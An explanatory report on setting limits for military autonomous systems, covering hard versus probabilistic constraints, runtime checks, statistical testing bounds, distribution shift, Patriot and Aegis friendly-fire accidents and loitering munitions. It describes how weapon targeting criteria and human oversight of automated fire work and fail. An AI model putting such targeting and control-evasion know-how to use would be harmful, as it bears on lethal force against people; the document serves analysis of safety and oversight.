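# Setting limits on military autonomous systems whose behaviour is learned or probabilistic

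## What a mission order can fix in advance and what a learned policy leaves open

A military autonomous system is a vehicle, weapon or piece of software that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Commanders have long set written limits on where such a system may go, when it must stop, which kinds of target it may engage and which actions need permission. Engineers used to write the system's own rules too, so a patient reader could work out what it would do. Many newer systems run on neural networks, which get their behaviour from training instead. Orders can still set the same limits, but what the system does within them is harder to predict, and some limits now depend on a network correctly recognising what is in front of it. A planner therefore has to know which limits will hold on every run, which will hold only with a stated probability, and which nobody can yet express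 in a form a machine could apply.

### One patrol order, two drones

Suppose a planner gives two small drones the same mission order, meaning the tasks, limits and permissions that a system gets before or during a mission. Each drone must patrol the same ten kilometres of road for one hour, staying below 300 metres and inside a box two kilometres wide. It must mark military trucks with a laser so that another aircraft can strike them, but it must never mark an ambulance. It must also ask the operator before leaving the road to follow anything.

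The first drone follows rules an engineer wrote. It flies from waypoint to waypoint, marks any vehicle whose length, heat and speed fall within ranges the operator typed in, and flies straight home when the battery drops below 30 per cent. The second drone runs a neural network. Its makers trained it in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the network over many practice flights to raise a score. The network takes in camera images, position and speed, and outputs commands to turn, climb or mark.

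Each drone has a policy, a rule that takes what the system observes and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. A deterministic policy is a function a = π(o), where o is the observation and a is the action. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability π(a | o), and the system draws one. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy in nearly the same way, as the rule that computes a command from the robot's state. "Observation" suits a patrol better than "state" because a drone never has the true state of the road, only what its sensors return. A policy does not have to be learned. The first drone's policy fits on a page, while the second's is a very large set of numerical weights and counts as learned because nobody has written down its response to every situation.

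Several things can make a drone hard to predict, and people often confuse them. One is deliberate randomness. A patrol that varies its route is harder to ambush, and reinforcement learning normally needs random actions during training so that the learner tries new things. This source of unpredictability is the easiest to deal with, because the designers know the probabilities and can remove the randomness by having the drone always take the most probable action.

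The environment is another source of uncertainty. Brunke and colleagues write a robot's motion as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), so the next state depends on the present state x(k), the command u(k) and a noise term w(k) that nobody controls. The noise term includes wind and errors in the dynamics model. The robot may also share its surroundings with other agents whose plans it does not know, such as the driver of the truck. These uncertainties affect both drones. An unforecast gust can carry even the rule-following drone somewhere unexpected.

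The remaining problem, generalisation, affects only the second drone, whose network must respond to inputs on which nobody has tested it. This would be a problem even if there were no randomness and the same image always produced the same command. Even a small greyscale image, 64 pixels by 64 with 256 levels of grey, has 256 to the power 4,096 possible values, a number with 9,865 digits. Testers can try a few million. For the rest, the output depends on the weights that training produced, and small differences can matter. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, gives the examples of a camera angle or an object slightly unlike those in training. A deterministic network is therefore repeatable, in that an investigator can replay the recorded input after an accident and get the same command, but it is not predictable, because the planner could not have listed the commands beforehand.

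Anyone can read the first drone's rules, but that does not make it safe. If the road bends, the straight line home may leave the box. If an ambulance is built on a truck chassis, the drone will mark it every time. Schraagen cites Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns developed in the 1970s without AI to defend ships against incoming missiles. They will also destroy a friendly target that matches their criteria.

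For this reason Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, advise regulators to focus on specific functions and worry less about the technique or the label "AI". They give anti-personnel mines as an example of an automated function that raises ethical problems without any AI. Many people are troubled by facial recognition that picks out human targets, but generally not by a robot that plans its path with a learned obstacle recogniser. On the patrol drones, the functions would be navigation, obstacle avoidance, vehicle recognition and marking. A designer could mix learned and handwritten functions, with a learned recogniser on the first drone or a handwritten return-home rule on the second. The advice seems right, but Conn and colleagues also point out that the parts interact, so an error in one can set off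 errors in others, and the cause is then hard to trace. For example, a drone with a sound navigator and a sound recogniser can still perform badly if the navigator keeps choosing angles from which the recogniser works poorly.

### Automated, autonomous and bounded

Armed forces usually draw the line elsewhere, between automated and autonomous systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive covering the ministry's AI projects, defines an autonomous system as one that can take high-level goals from people, perceive its surroundings and choose among several courses of action. Such a system does not depend on human oversight, though oversight may still be present. The ministry adds that the system's overall activity may be predictable while its individual actions are not. An automated system can only "perform pre-programmed actions".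 The second drone fits the description of an autonomous system fairly well, because the operator knows that it will patrol the road but not when it will turn.

The ministry also acknowledges that an autonomous system may change its own behaviour by learning during use. Tests done before such a change would not cover the changed system. The directive therefore requires teams that update an AI component to retest old behaviours as well as test new ones.

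The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition applies however the system does this, and Schraagen points out that the 1970s ship guns qualify. An armed version of the first drone would therefore be automated under the British wording but autonomous under the American. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The American text, last revised in January 2023, may also change soon. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

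Schraagen's solution is to stop dividing weapons into autonomous and non-autonomous ones. Schraagen applies to machines the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people choose sensibly within a simplified model of a world too complicated to compute. Full autonomy would mean surviving across environments, functioning without help and setting one's own goals, and no weapon does all of that. Every existing system works from a simplified model of its situation, within parameters that people supplied. Schraagen therefore separates mission autonomy, which covers what the system should do and within which constraints (here, the patrol order), from platform autonomy, which covers what the machine does by itself once someone has released it (each turn over the road). People decide the mission side, sometimes with hundreds of them involved over months.

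Eggert, a contributor to the same volume, objects that control before release does not amount to control afterwards. A programmer sets a class of targets, the machine later picks an individual from that class, and it may never be clear why it picked that one. Schraagen replies that such a weapon would not have been properly tested and that commanders would not accept it. That reply works if testing can establish what the machine will do within its bounds. Testing can often do this, more or less, for written rules. For a learned policy, it yields a statistical statement that, when its strength is calculated, is weaker than most people expect.

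### What kind of promise a limit makes

A planner can insist on "stay below 300 metres" more strictly than on "never mark an ambulance", although the two look alike in an order. To comply with the first, the drone only has to measure its altitude, but to comply with the second it has to recognise ambulances.

Brunke and colleagues rank limits by strictness, expressing each limit as a function c that must not rise above zero. For the ceiling, c is the altitude minus 300. A hard limit requires c ≤ 0 at every step of every run. A probabilistic limit requires only that Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, for some stated p below one. Soft constraints are the least strict and only encourage compliance, for instance by subtracting points in training when the drone climbs too high.

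A probability of staying within limits means little unless it is clear whether it applies to each decision or to the whole mission. Suppose the second drone makes one decision a second and has a 99.99 per cent chance of staying in its box at each one. If the errors are independent, its chance of staying inside for a full hour is 0.9999 to the power 3,600, or about 70 per cent, so about three in ten hour-long patrols would break the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its safety constraint over the task's whole time horizon, which is closer to what a commander means by a safe mission. With a tolerance δ, the system must stay in the safe set from start to finish with probability at least 1 − δ.

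Much reinforcement-learning work limits violations only on average. It gives each violation a score and keeps the expected total per run below a set limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that such a limit protects no individual run. An average of 0.1 violations per patrol could mean one violation in every tenth patrol, or ninety-nine patrols without violations and one in which the drone marks ten ambulances.

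*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft limits for preferences or for lapses from which the system can recover. Hard limits need an accurate model of how the machine moves, and they make it cautious. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, so a limit that only checks whether the drone is still inside its permitted area acts too late. The drone has to start braking 50 metres short of the edge, plus a margin for wind and position error, and the planner loses that strip of the patrol area. The guarantee holds only under the model's assumptions, so it lapses if, for example, the wind exceeds the value in the model.

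The information the drone needs to follow a limit matters at least as much. Instruments measure position, time and altitude directly, so limits on them are measurable. The usual example is a geofence, a boundary in space that the system must not cross. Instruments can fail, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation, but engineers can say how accurate an altimeter is and fit a second one. The limit "never mark an ambulance" is recognition-dependent because it holds only if the drone classifies the vehicle correctly.

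If a recogniser correctly identifies 98 of every 100 ambulances and takes the other two for trucks, a checker that blocks the laser whenever the label reads "ambulance" can work perfectly and the drone will still mark two ambulances in a hundred. *Physical AI* makes the general point that proving a plan satisfies a logical formula does not prove that the terms in the formula match the right things in the world. Even if the order uses the word "never", the drone has some probability of marking an ambulance each time it encounters one. Engineers can lower that probability by tuning the recogniser so that anything faintly like an ambulance blocks the laser, but then more military trucks get away.

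| Limit in the patrol order | What the drone must know | What the planner can require |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the box | Its position and speed | A hard limit, given sound navigation and room to brake |
| Stay below 300 metres | Its altitude | A hard limit, given a sound altimeter and a margin for gusts |
| End the patrol after one hour | The time | A hard limit |
| Ask before leaving the road | Its position, and whether a reply has come | A hard limit, if silence counts as "no" |
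| Never mark an ambulance | What the vehicle is | A probability per encounter |

A planner can sometimes replace a limit that depends on the system recognising something with a measurable one, such as "no marking within 500 metres of the hospital". The new limit is much firmer, but it covers different cases and does not protect an ambulance on the open road.

### Where a limit can act

Developers can build a limit in during training by penalising violations or capping their expected level, which changes what the policy tends to do. The survey *Physical AI* describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which learners without constraints earned high scores while breaking the safety limits. Constrained methods do better, but according to the survey, neither of the two it compares guarantees that any single run will stay within the limits. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues,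 2026) likewise argues that prompts to generative models are not enforceable constraints, and that a penalty does not turn a rule into a hard constraint.

A limit can also apply at run time. In what engineers call runtime assurance, a separate, simpler component checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces unsafe ones. This component can enforce a hard limit even if nobody understands the policy, because it only has to check the policy's commands. It needs fresh measurements, enough time to intervene and a safe alternative to switch to. If it uses the same faulty position reading as the policy, both go wrong at once. The 2025 review of safe reinforcement learning suggests combining soft penalties in training with a hard filter in operation.

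Commanders can also decide where and when to send the drone, or whether to send it at all. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a clear statement of the approved operational design domain, meaning the environment in which the AI has been shown to perform acceptably, and monitoring to check that the system stays within it. This is the crudest of the controls and does not change the learned policy, but it is the only one that keeps the drone in the conditions to which the test results apply.

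### What a run of clean missions proves

Suppose the second drone flies n test missions and never breaks a given limit. How often might it break that limit in future?

Let p be the true chance of a violation per mission. If the missions are independent, the chance of no violations in n missions is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* gives the bound for small trials as 13.9 per cent after twenty clean runs and 5.8 per cent after fifty. The bound falls to about 1 per cent after 300 clean missions and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A drone with a violation rate above 1 per cent would complete 300 clean missions in a row less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean that the true rate is probably 1 per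 cent.

One violation in 10,000 missions is not a strict limit for a component that might mark an ambulance as a target, but supporting a claim that the component meets it takes about 30,000 missions without a violation.

The method also works when some tests end in failure. *CORE-RL* (2026), a procedure for evaluating learned policies from the outside, counts k failures in N test episodes. It then finds the failure rate p at which a result that good or better would have only a small chance δ of occurring, and certifies the policy only if p is below the required threshold. It needs no access to the network, which is useful when a supplier will not provide it. Certifying a failure rate of 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 59 episodes without a failure. When the threshold is much stricter, a single failure can add many missions to the test. One failure in 3,000 missions raises the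 bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent, and bringing it back to 0.1 takes roughly 4,740 missions in all, with no second failure.

Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent per sortie, the chance of at least one violation in a thousand sorties is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. If a commander wants a 95 per cent chance of completing those thousand sorties without a violation, the rate must be about 0.005 per cent per sortie. Supporting that figure would take some 58,000 test missions without a violation, and few test programmes for a military drone could fly that many.

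All of this also assumes that the missions are independent and that each one tests the limit. Three hundred flights over one range, in one week, with one crew, are not independent, because they share the same unusual conditions. Long flights also add less evidence than they seem to, since *Physical AI* points out that an episode of 1,000 steps still counts as one trial. The second assumption is easier to overlook. If ambulances appeared in only thirty of the 300 missions, once each, only those thirty encounters count as evidence about ambulances, and the bound is about 10 per cent per encounter.

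In simulation, testers can find rare faults with far fewer runs than plain repetition would take, either by searching for disturbances that make a policy fail or by oversampling failures and correcting their estimates for the oversampling. But the estimates hold only for the simulator's physics and its assumptions about what will go wrong. More runs will not reveal a fault that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

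### When the conditions change

The calculation also assumes that the test missions are representative of the real ones, which is its weakest premise in war. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. *Physical AI* gives examples from ordinary robotics. A network that chose grasps for a suction gripper succeeded on 98 per cent of basic objects but on 58 per cent of deliberately awkward ones. A model that judged from video whether a task had succeeded scored 99 per cent on its training footage and 62 per cent on new footage. More trials under the original conditions would not have revealed either drop.

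The patrol drone shows how this affects the 3/n rule. Suppose all 3,000 clean missions took place in clear weather, and one patrol in twenty in the real campaign meets smoke. The bound for clear weather is 0.1 per cent, but the bound for smoke is 100 per cent because no missions tested it. The bound for the campaign is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 5.1 per cent, fifty times the figure in the test report. The true rate is surely lower. If the drone fails in one smoky patrol out of ten, the overall rate is about 0.6 per cent, and a thousand sorties are almost certain to include a violation. But nobody could have learned the one-in-ten figure from the 3,000 missions. Another 3,000 clean missions in clear weather would halve the clear-weather term and leave the smoke term unchanged.

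An enemy who discovers that the recogniser fails on vehicles under netting will put netting over all of them, and the rare case becomes common. When a team buys a civilian robot for military use, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the team to identify the "military delta", the gap between the probably benign conditions the robot was designed for and those of defence, and to test how far performance drops across it. Networks do work in wars, and Schraagen cites a 2023 report of Ukrainian drones identifying and attacking military objects by themselves. Lindsay, another contributor to the same book, therefore goes too far when he holds, as quoted by Schraagen, that AI relies on large-scale data and stable collective judgments and that war destroys both. But the networks' test results go out of date faster in war than they would in a warehouse.

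A network given unfamiliar input still returns a command, and unless engineers have added a monitor, nothing flags that the command may be unreliable. The ministry's directive therefore requires teams to demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the approved domain, as well as good performance within it. For the patrol drone, safe behaviour could simply mean switching off the laser and flying home without leaving the box.

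## Air-defence systems that fire within limits their operators set

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are real systems that work like the rule-following patrol drone. They apply rules that engineers wrote, with values that officers choose before the shooting starts. None of the rules are learned, yet Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

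### What operators enter in advance

Phalanx, the ship-defence gun, has the simplest rules of the three. Its computer measures a contact's speed and determines whether its path threatens the ship. The crew can adjust the range of speeds that counts as a threat. In automatic mode, the gun fires at any contact that meets the criteria, friendly or enemy, so the crew must either keep friendly aircraft clear or stop the gun from firing.

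Crews of American cruisers and destroyers write "doctrine statements" for Aegis, the ships' radar and missile system. Each statement pairs a description of a track with an action. The description can include speed, altitude, heading, range, sector and identity, and the action can be anything from labelling the track to firing at it.

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile battery, used against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of working with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft,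 and Hawley objects that its automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement.

Both Aegis and Patriot use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a friendly transponder may be broken or the battery may lack the right codes. Commanders set a weapon status, which determines how much proof a crew needs before firing. Under "weapons tight", crews may engage only tracks identified as hostile, while under "weapons free" they may engage anything not identified as friendly.

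### One rule and two tracks

The real thresholds are secret, but an invented rule shows how the logic works. Suppose a battery in automatic mode fires at any track that meets every condition in the left-hand column below. It has two tracks, an enemy missile and a friendly jet whose transponder has failed. The jet is descending towards an airfield behind the battery.

| Condition | Enemy missile | Friendly jet |
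|---|---|---|
| In the northern sector | Yes | Yes |
| Faster than 200 metres a second | 700, so yes | 230, so yes |
| Losing height | Yes | Yes |
| Course passes within 3 km of the battery | 0.2 km, so yes | 2 km, so yes |
| No valid IFF reply | Yes | Yes |
| Launchers at "ready" | Yes | Yes |

The battery fires at both the jet and the missile. Every measurement is correct, and an investigator who replayed the jet's track would get the same result every time. The investigator could also see that raising the speed threshold to 400 metres a second would spare the jet and still catch the missile. But that change would also let through a subsonic cruise missile, which flies at about the same speed as the jet, so no speed threshold can separate the two.

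Another fix is to require the conditions to hold for 20 seconds before the rule applies. The jet might turn towards its runway in that time and no longer meet them, but the missile would come 14 kilometres closer. If the radar first saw the missile at 40 kilometres, it would arrive after 57 seconds, so the delay would use about a third of the time available.

The officer wants to shoot enemy missiles, and the rule uses measurements such as speed and descent as proxies for recognising them. All its conditions are measurable, which was supposed to be the safer kind of limit, but the system can apply them correctly and still misidentify a target.

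### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at the battery. When the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply, the crew fired. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 kilometres.

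*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's report on the British inquiry, describes a case much like the invented example. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

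The board concluded that the Tornado failed to reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and never saw the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to the battery's isolation and not to the sophistication of its software.

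Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. Even a minute is not long to query a track through somebody else's radio. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have been enough. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

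The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and without negligence. The software and the crew had both followed their rules, but a friendly aircraft met the criteria those rules set for firing.

### The Hornet

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not launch anything until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. This precaution contributed to the next accident, on 2 April.

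According to Hawley, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Readiness was the last unmet condition for firing, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

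Central Command's summary describes the decision differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the Hornet for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre deliberately ordered two missiles launched. In both versions people acted on a missile track that was wrong. A clearer display of the engagement mode would help prevent a misunderstood order, but it wouldn't prevent a deliberate order based on a wrong track.

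The apparent agreement between batteries may have been very weak evidence. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery did not independently confirm the first battery's reading, because the two radars had produced the error together.

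In a third incident, between the two shootings, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the battery's crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover.

### Why the operators did not catch the errors

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out how few enemy missiles Patriot had to pick out from the friendly traffic. In thirty days, batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot also mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, which amounts to about 0.005 per cent of sorties but 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements. Had Iraq fired ninety missiles and Patriot engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 2 per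 cent of engagements. The board judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war.

Operators were supposed to supply the judgment the system lacked. Hawley blames automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output that leads people to monitor it less and accept its recommendations. Patriot units encouraged this bias with a culture of "trusting the system without question", and Army investigators criticised training built on rote drills. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. After a Patriot shot down the Hornet, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to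 do.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley also favours better supervision but doubts how much it can achieve, because people are bad at staying alert through long quiet periods and at regaining a grasp of the situation within seconds. The doubt seems justified, and the Tornado case adds to it. An operator can correct a machine only by knowing something the machine does not, and this crew had little more to go on than the missile symbol and the missing reply. Another button would have let them overrule the classification, but only something like a working data link might have given them a reason to do so.

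People can also make mistakes when the computer's data is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it descending, like an attacker. Automation bias cannot explain this error, since trusting the system's altitude data would have helped. *Machine Failing* traces part of the confusion to the display, which had no indicator for rate of change of altitude, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator during development but was overruled.

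### Whether the errors could be found and fixed

Defenders of written rules can fairly reply that errors in them can be corrected, because someone can find the faulty line, change it, and replay the recorded track to check the fix. Neural networks can't be corrected in quite the same way.

The reply partly holds for the Tornado. Investigators identified the broad criteria, the missing codes and the power failure that gave no warning, and each had an obvious remedy. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists upgrades including satellite radio links for battalions and software that better identifies and classifies airborne objects, but it gives no error rates from before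 or after the changes.

Known faults in Patriot were not always repaired. Operational tests before the war had shown it misclassifying tracks, but Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and training did not tell operators about it. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that poor IFF performance, familiar from exercises, had never been properly fixed. A starker case came in 1991, when a timing error that grew the longer the system ran let an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, killing 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists knew of the error and had written a patch, but had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart.

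The Army wrote a large software update, PDB-6, to address many of the deficiencies found in Iraq. Hawley wrote that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" during the update's operational test. Hawley also reports that the test unit was badly prepared, so the software may not have been the only cause. A decade later, Hawley was still reporting similar incidents in tests of later upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned. By then, training included cases like those of 2003 and crews learned to question the system's classifications, but courses were not substantially longer.

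The bluntest and most effective change came after Patriot shot down the Hornet, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so Hawley considers that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came and Patriot fired no more shots in that campaign, so the lack of further friendly losses to Patriot there is not evidence that the repairs worked.

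So the reply holds for a single threshold but is much weaker for the whole system of software, radios, codes and crews. Each part could be inspected, but the accidents came from combinations that nobody had tested. Replaying the Tornado's track through tighter criteria would show whether Patriot would now avoid firing on that Tornado, but it would not have revealed the danger of ordering launchers to ready.

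### The same gap in 2024

On 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet approaching its carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The cruiser's team mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, and the captain decided to shoot, so the launch was not automatic. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

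Much of the same information was missing as in 2003. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently and its data link had dropped out repeatedly, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down. Investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available. The Navy then found that the IFF software problem extended beyond the cruiser. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

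Those repairs, as TWZ describes them, correct existing software and retrain crews but do not add a learned classifier. Hawley noted in 2007 that Patriot's developers were already looking to artificial intelligence to solve their classification problems. A network trained on radar returns might distinguish a descending jet from a cruise missile where no speed threshold can. But if it mistook a jet for a missile, as Patriot did with the Tornado, an investigator would find no over-broad criterion to tighten. Engineers would have to retrain the network or put a separate check around it, then retest on the tracks it used to classify correctly.

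## Munitions that search an area for targets they recognise

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had at most a minute to notice its mistake. Nobody has even that long with a munition that finds its own target. The weapon flies to an area, looks for something that fits a description and dives into the first match. In fully automatic versions, no person sees the target beforehand, so every limit has to be in the weapon's settings before launch.

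### What the planner can set

Brimstone is a British missile fired from jets at armoured vehicles. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists its settings as a target position, the distances at which to start and stop searching, a self-destruct distance and an attack mode.

After launch, the missile cruises without searching until it reaches the start-search distance, where its radar begins to sweep the ground. If a vehicle matches, the missile tracks and attacks it. If the missile reaches the stop-search distance without a match, it stops searching and flies on until it self-destructs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calls the searched area a "kill box". According to Army Technology, the crew can also delay the search until the missile has passed a given point, which lets them fire it over their own troops. A crew firing several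 missiles can have them search separate areas or attack different vehicles in a column.

For a munition that circles for hours, the order also needs start and end times, and usually an altitude band. Altitude affects target recognition as well as airspace safety. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, note that how well a sensor separates targets from lookalikes depends on flight altitude, speed and viewing angle. An error rate measured at 150 metres is therefore a poor guide to performance at 600 metres.

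If the navigation works, the limits on position, time and altitude hold on every run, however badly the seeker performs. Self-destruction is a fairly safe default, because if a missile recognises nothing, only the missile is lost. The target description is harder to define precisely than these limits.

### From radar signals to pictures

Harpy, a drone from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), circles over an area and dives on air-defence radars that are transmitting. IAI's *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) describes it as fully autonomous, and according to IAI a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. A receiver can measure a radar signal's frequency, pulse length and repetition rate, so engineers can write the target description as ranges of numbers, much like Patriot's criteria.

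That description also shares a weakness with Patriot's, because a friendly radar of the same model would match it. The signal also doesn't show who is standing beside the antenna. But very few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so a planner can reasonably give Harpy a large area to search. The easiest way for a defender to counter Harpy is to switch the radar off.

Brimstone's task is harder because a tank does not emit a signal that identifies it, so the missile's algorithms have to recognise it from a radar image of the ground. According to Mulholland, 21 of 22 missiles hit in RAF trials in 2005, against both stationary and moving targets. With so few firings, the true miss rate could be as high as 20 per cent. Mulholland's slides also don't report how many buses or tractors the missiles passed over and ignored, which is the figure that matters most for civilians. After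 experience in Afghanistan, the manufacturer, MBDA, added laser guidance so that a person could pick out the target vehicle when civilians or friendly troops were close. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists a fire-and-forget mode alongside laser guidance.

IAI's successors to Harpy differ in how much they automate. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* explains that Harop has a camera and a satellite link, and that an operator selects the target while the drone circles. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a munition with both a camera and a radar receiver that automatically searches for and engages targets, whether or not they are transmitting. A camera makes it possible to find a radar that has been switched off, but it also creates a risk of mistaking other objects for targets because they look similar.

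Suppose a planner wants to hit fuel trucks, which do not transmit and may look like any other lorry on radar. Engineers therefore train a neural network on pictures of them. The planner orders the munition to search a set box between 10.00 and 10.20, stay between 100 and 200 metres, attack fuel trucks, and self-destruct if none appears. The software applies the box, times and altitudes by comparing instrument readings with the numbers in the order, as it would for Harpy or Brimstone. To decide what counts as a fuel truck, it gets a score from the network for each object in view, say 0.93, and attacks if the score exceeds a confidence threshold, say 0.9.

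The drone therefore attacks whatever the network scores above 0.9, which may include a milk tanker. An engineer can list the frequencies Harpy will accept, but nobody can list the images that would score above 0.9. A score of 0.9 also cannot be read as a 90 per cent chance of being right unless someone has checked the scores against objects like those in the box.

### Learned recognition over Ukraine

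In most Ukrainian drones with learned guidance, a person still chooses the target. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, drawing on New York Times reporting, describes an attack near the occupied village of Borisivka. After jamming had stopped two ordinary drones, a Ukrainian pilot tried a Bumblebee, selected the building where a Russian drone team was sheltering and pressed a button. The pilot lost the link during the approach, but the software kept steering the drone towards the selected building and the drone struck it.

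The best public performance figures are for this kind of guidance. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Hit rates for small piloted drones rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent once software flew the last stretch. The range at which software could recognise targets grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions. These figures come from interviews rather than controlled trials, but the gain is large enough to explain why both armies want the technology.

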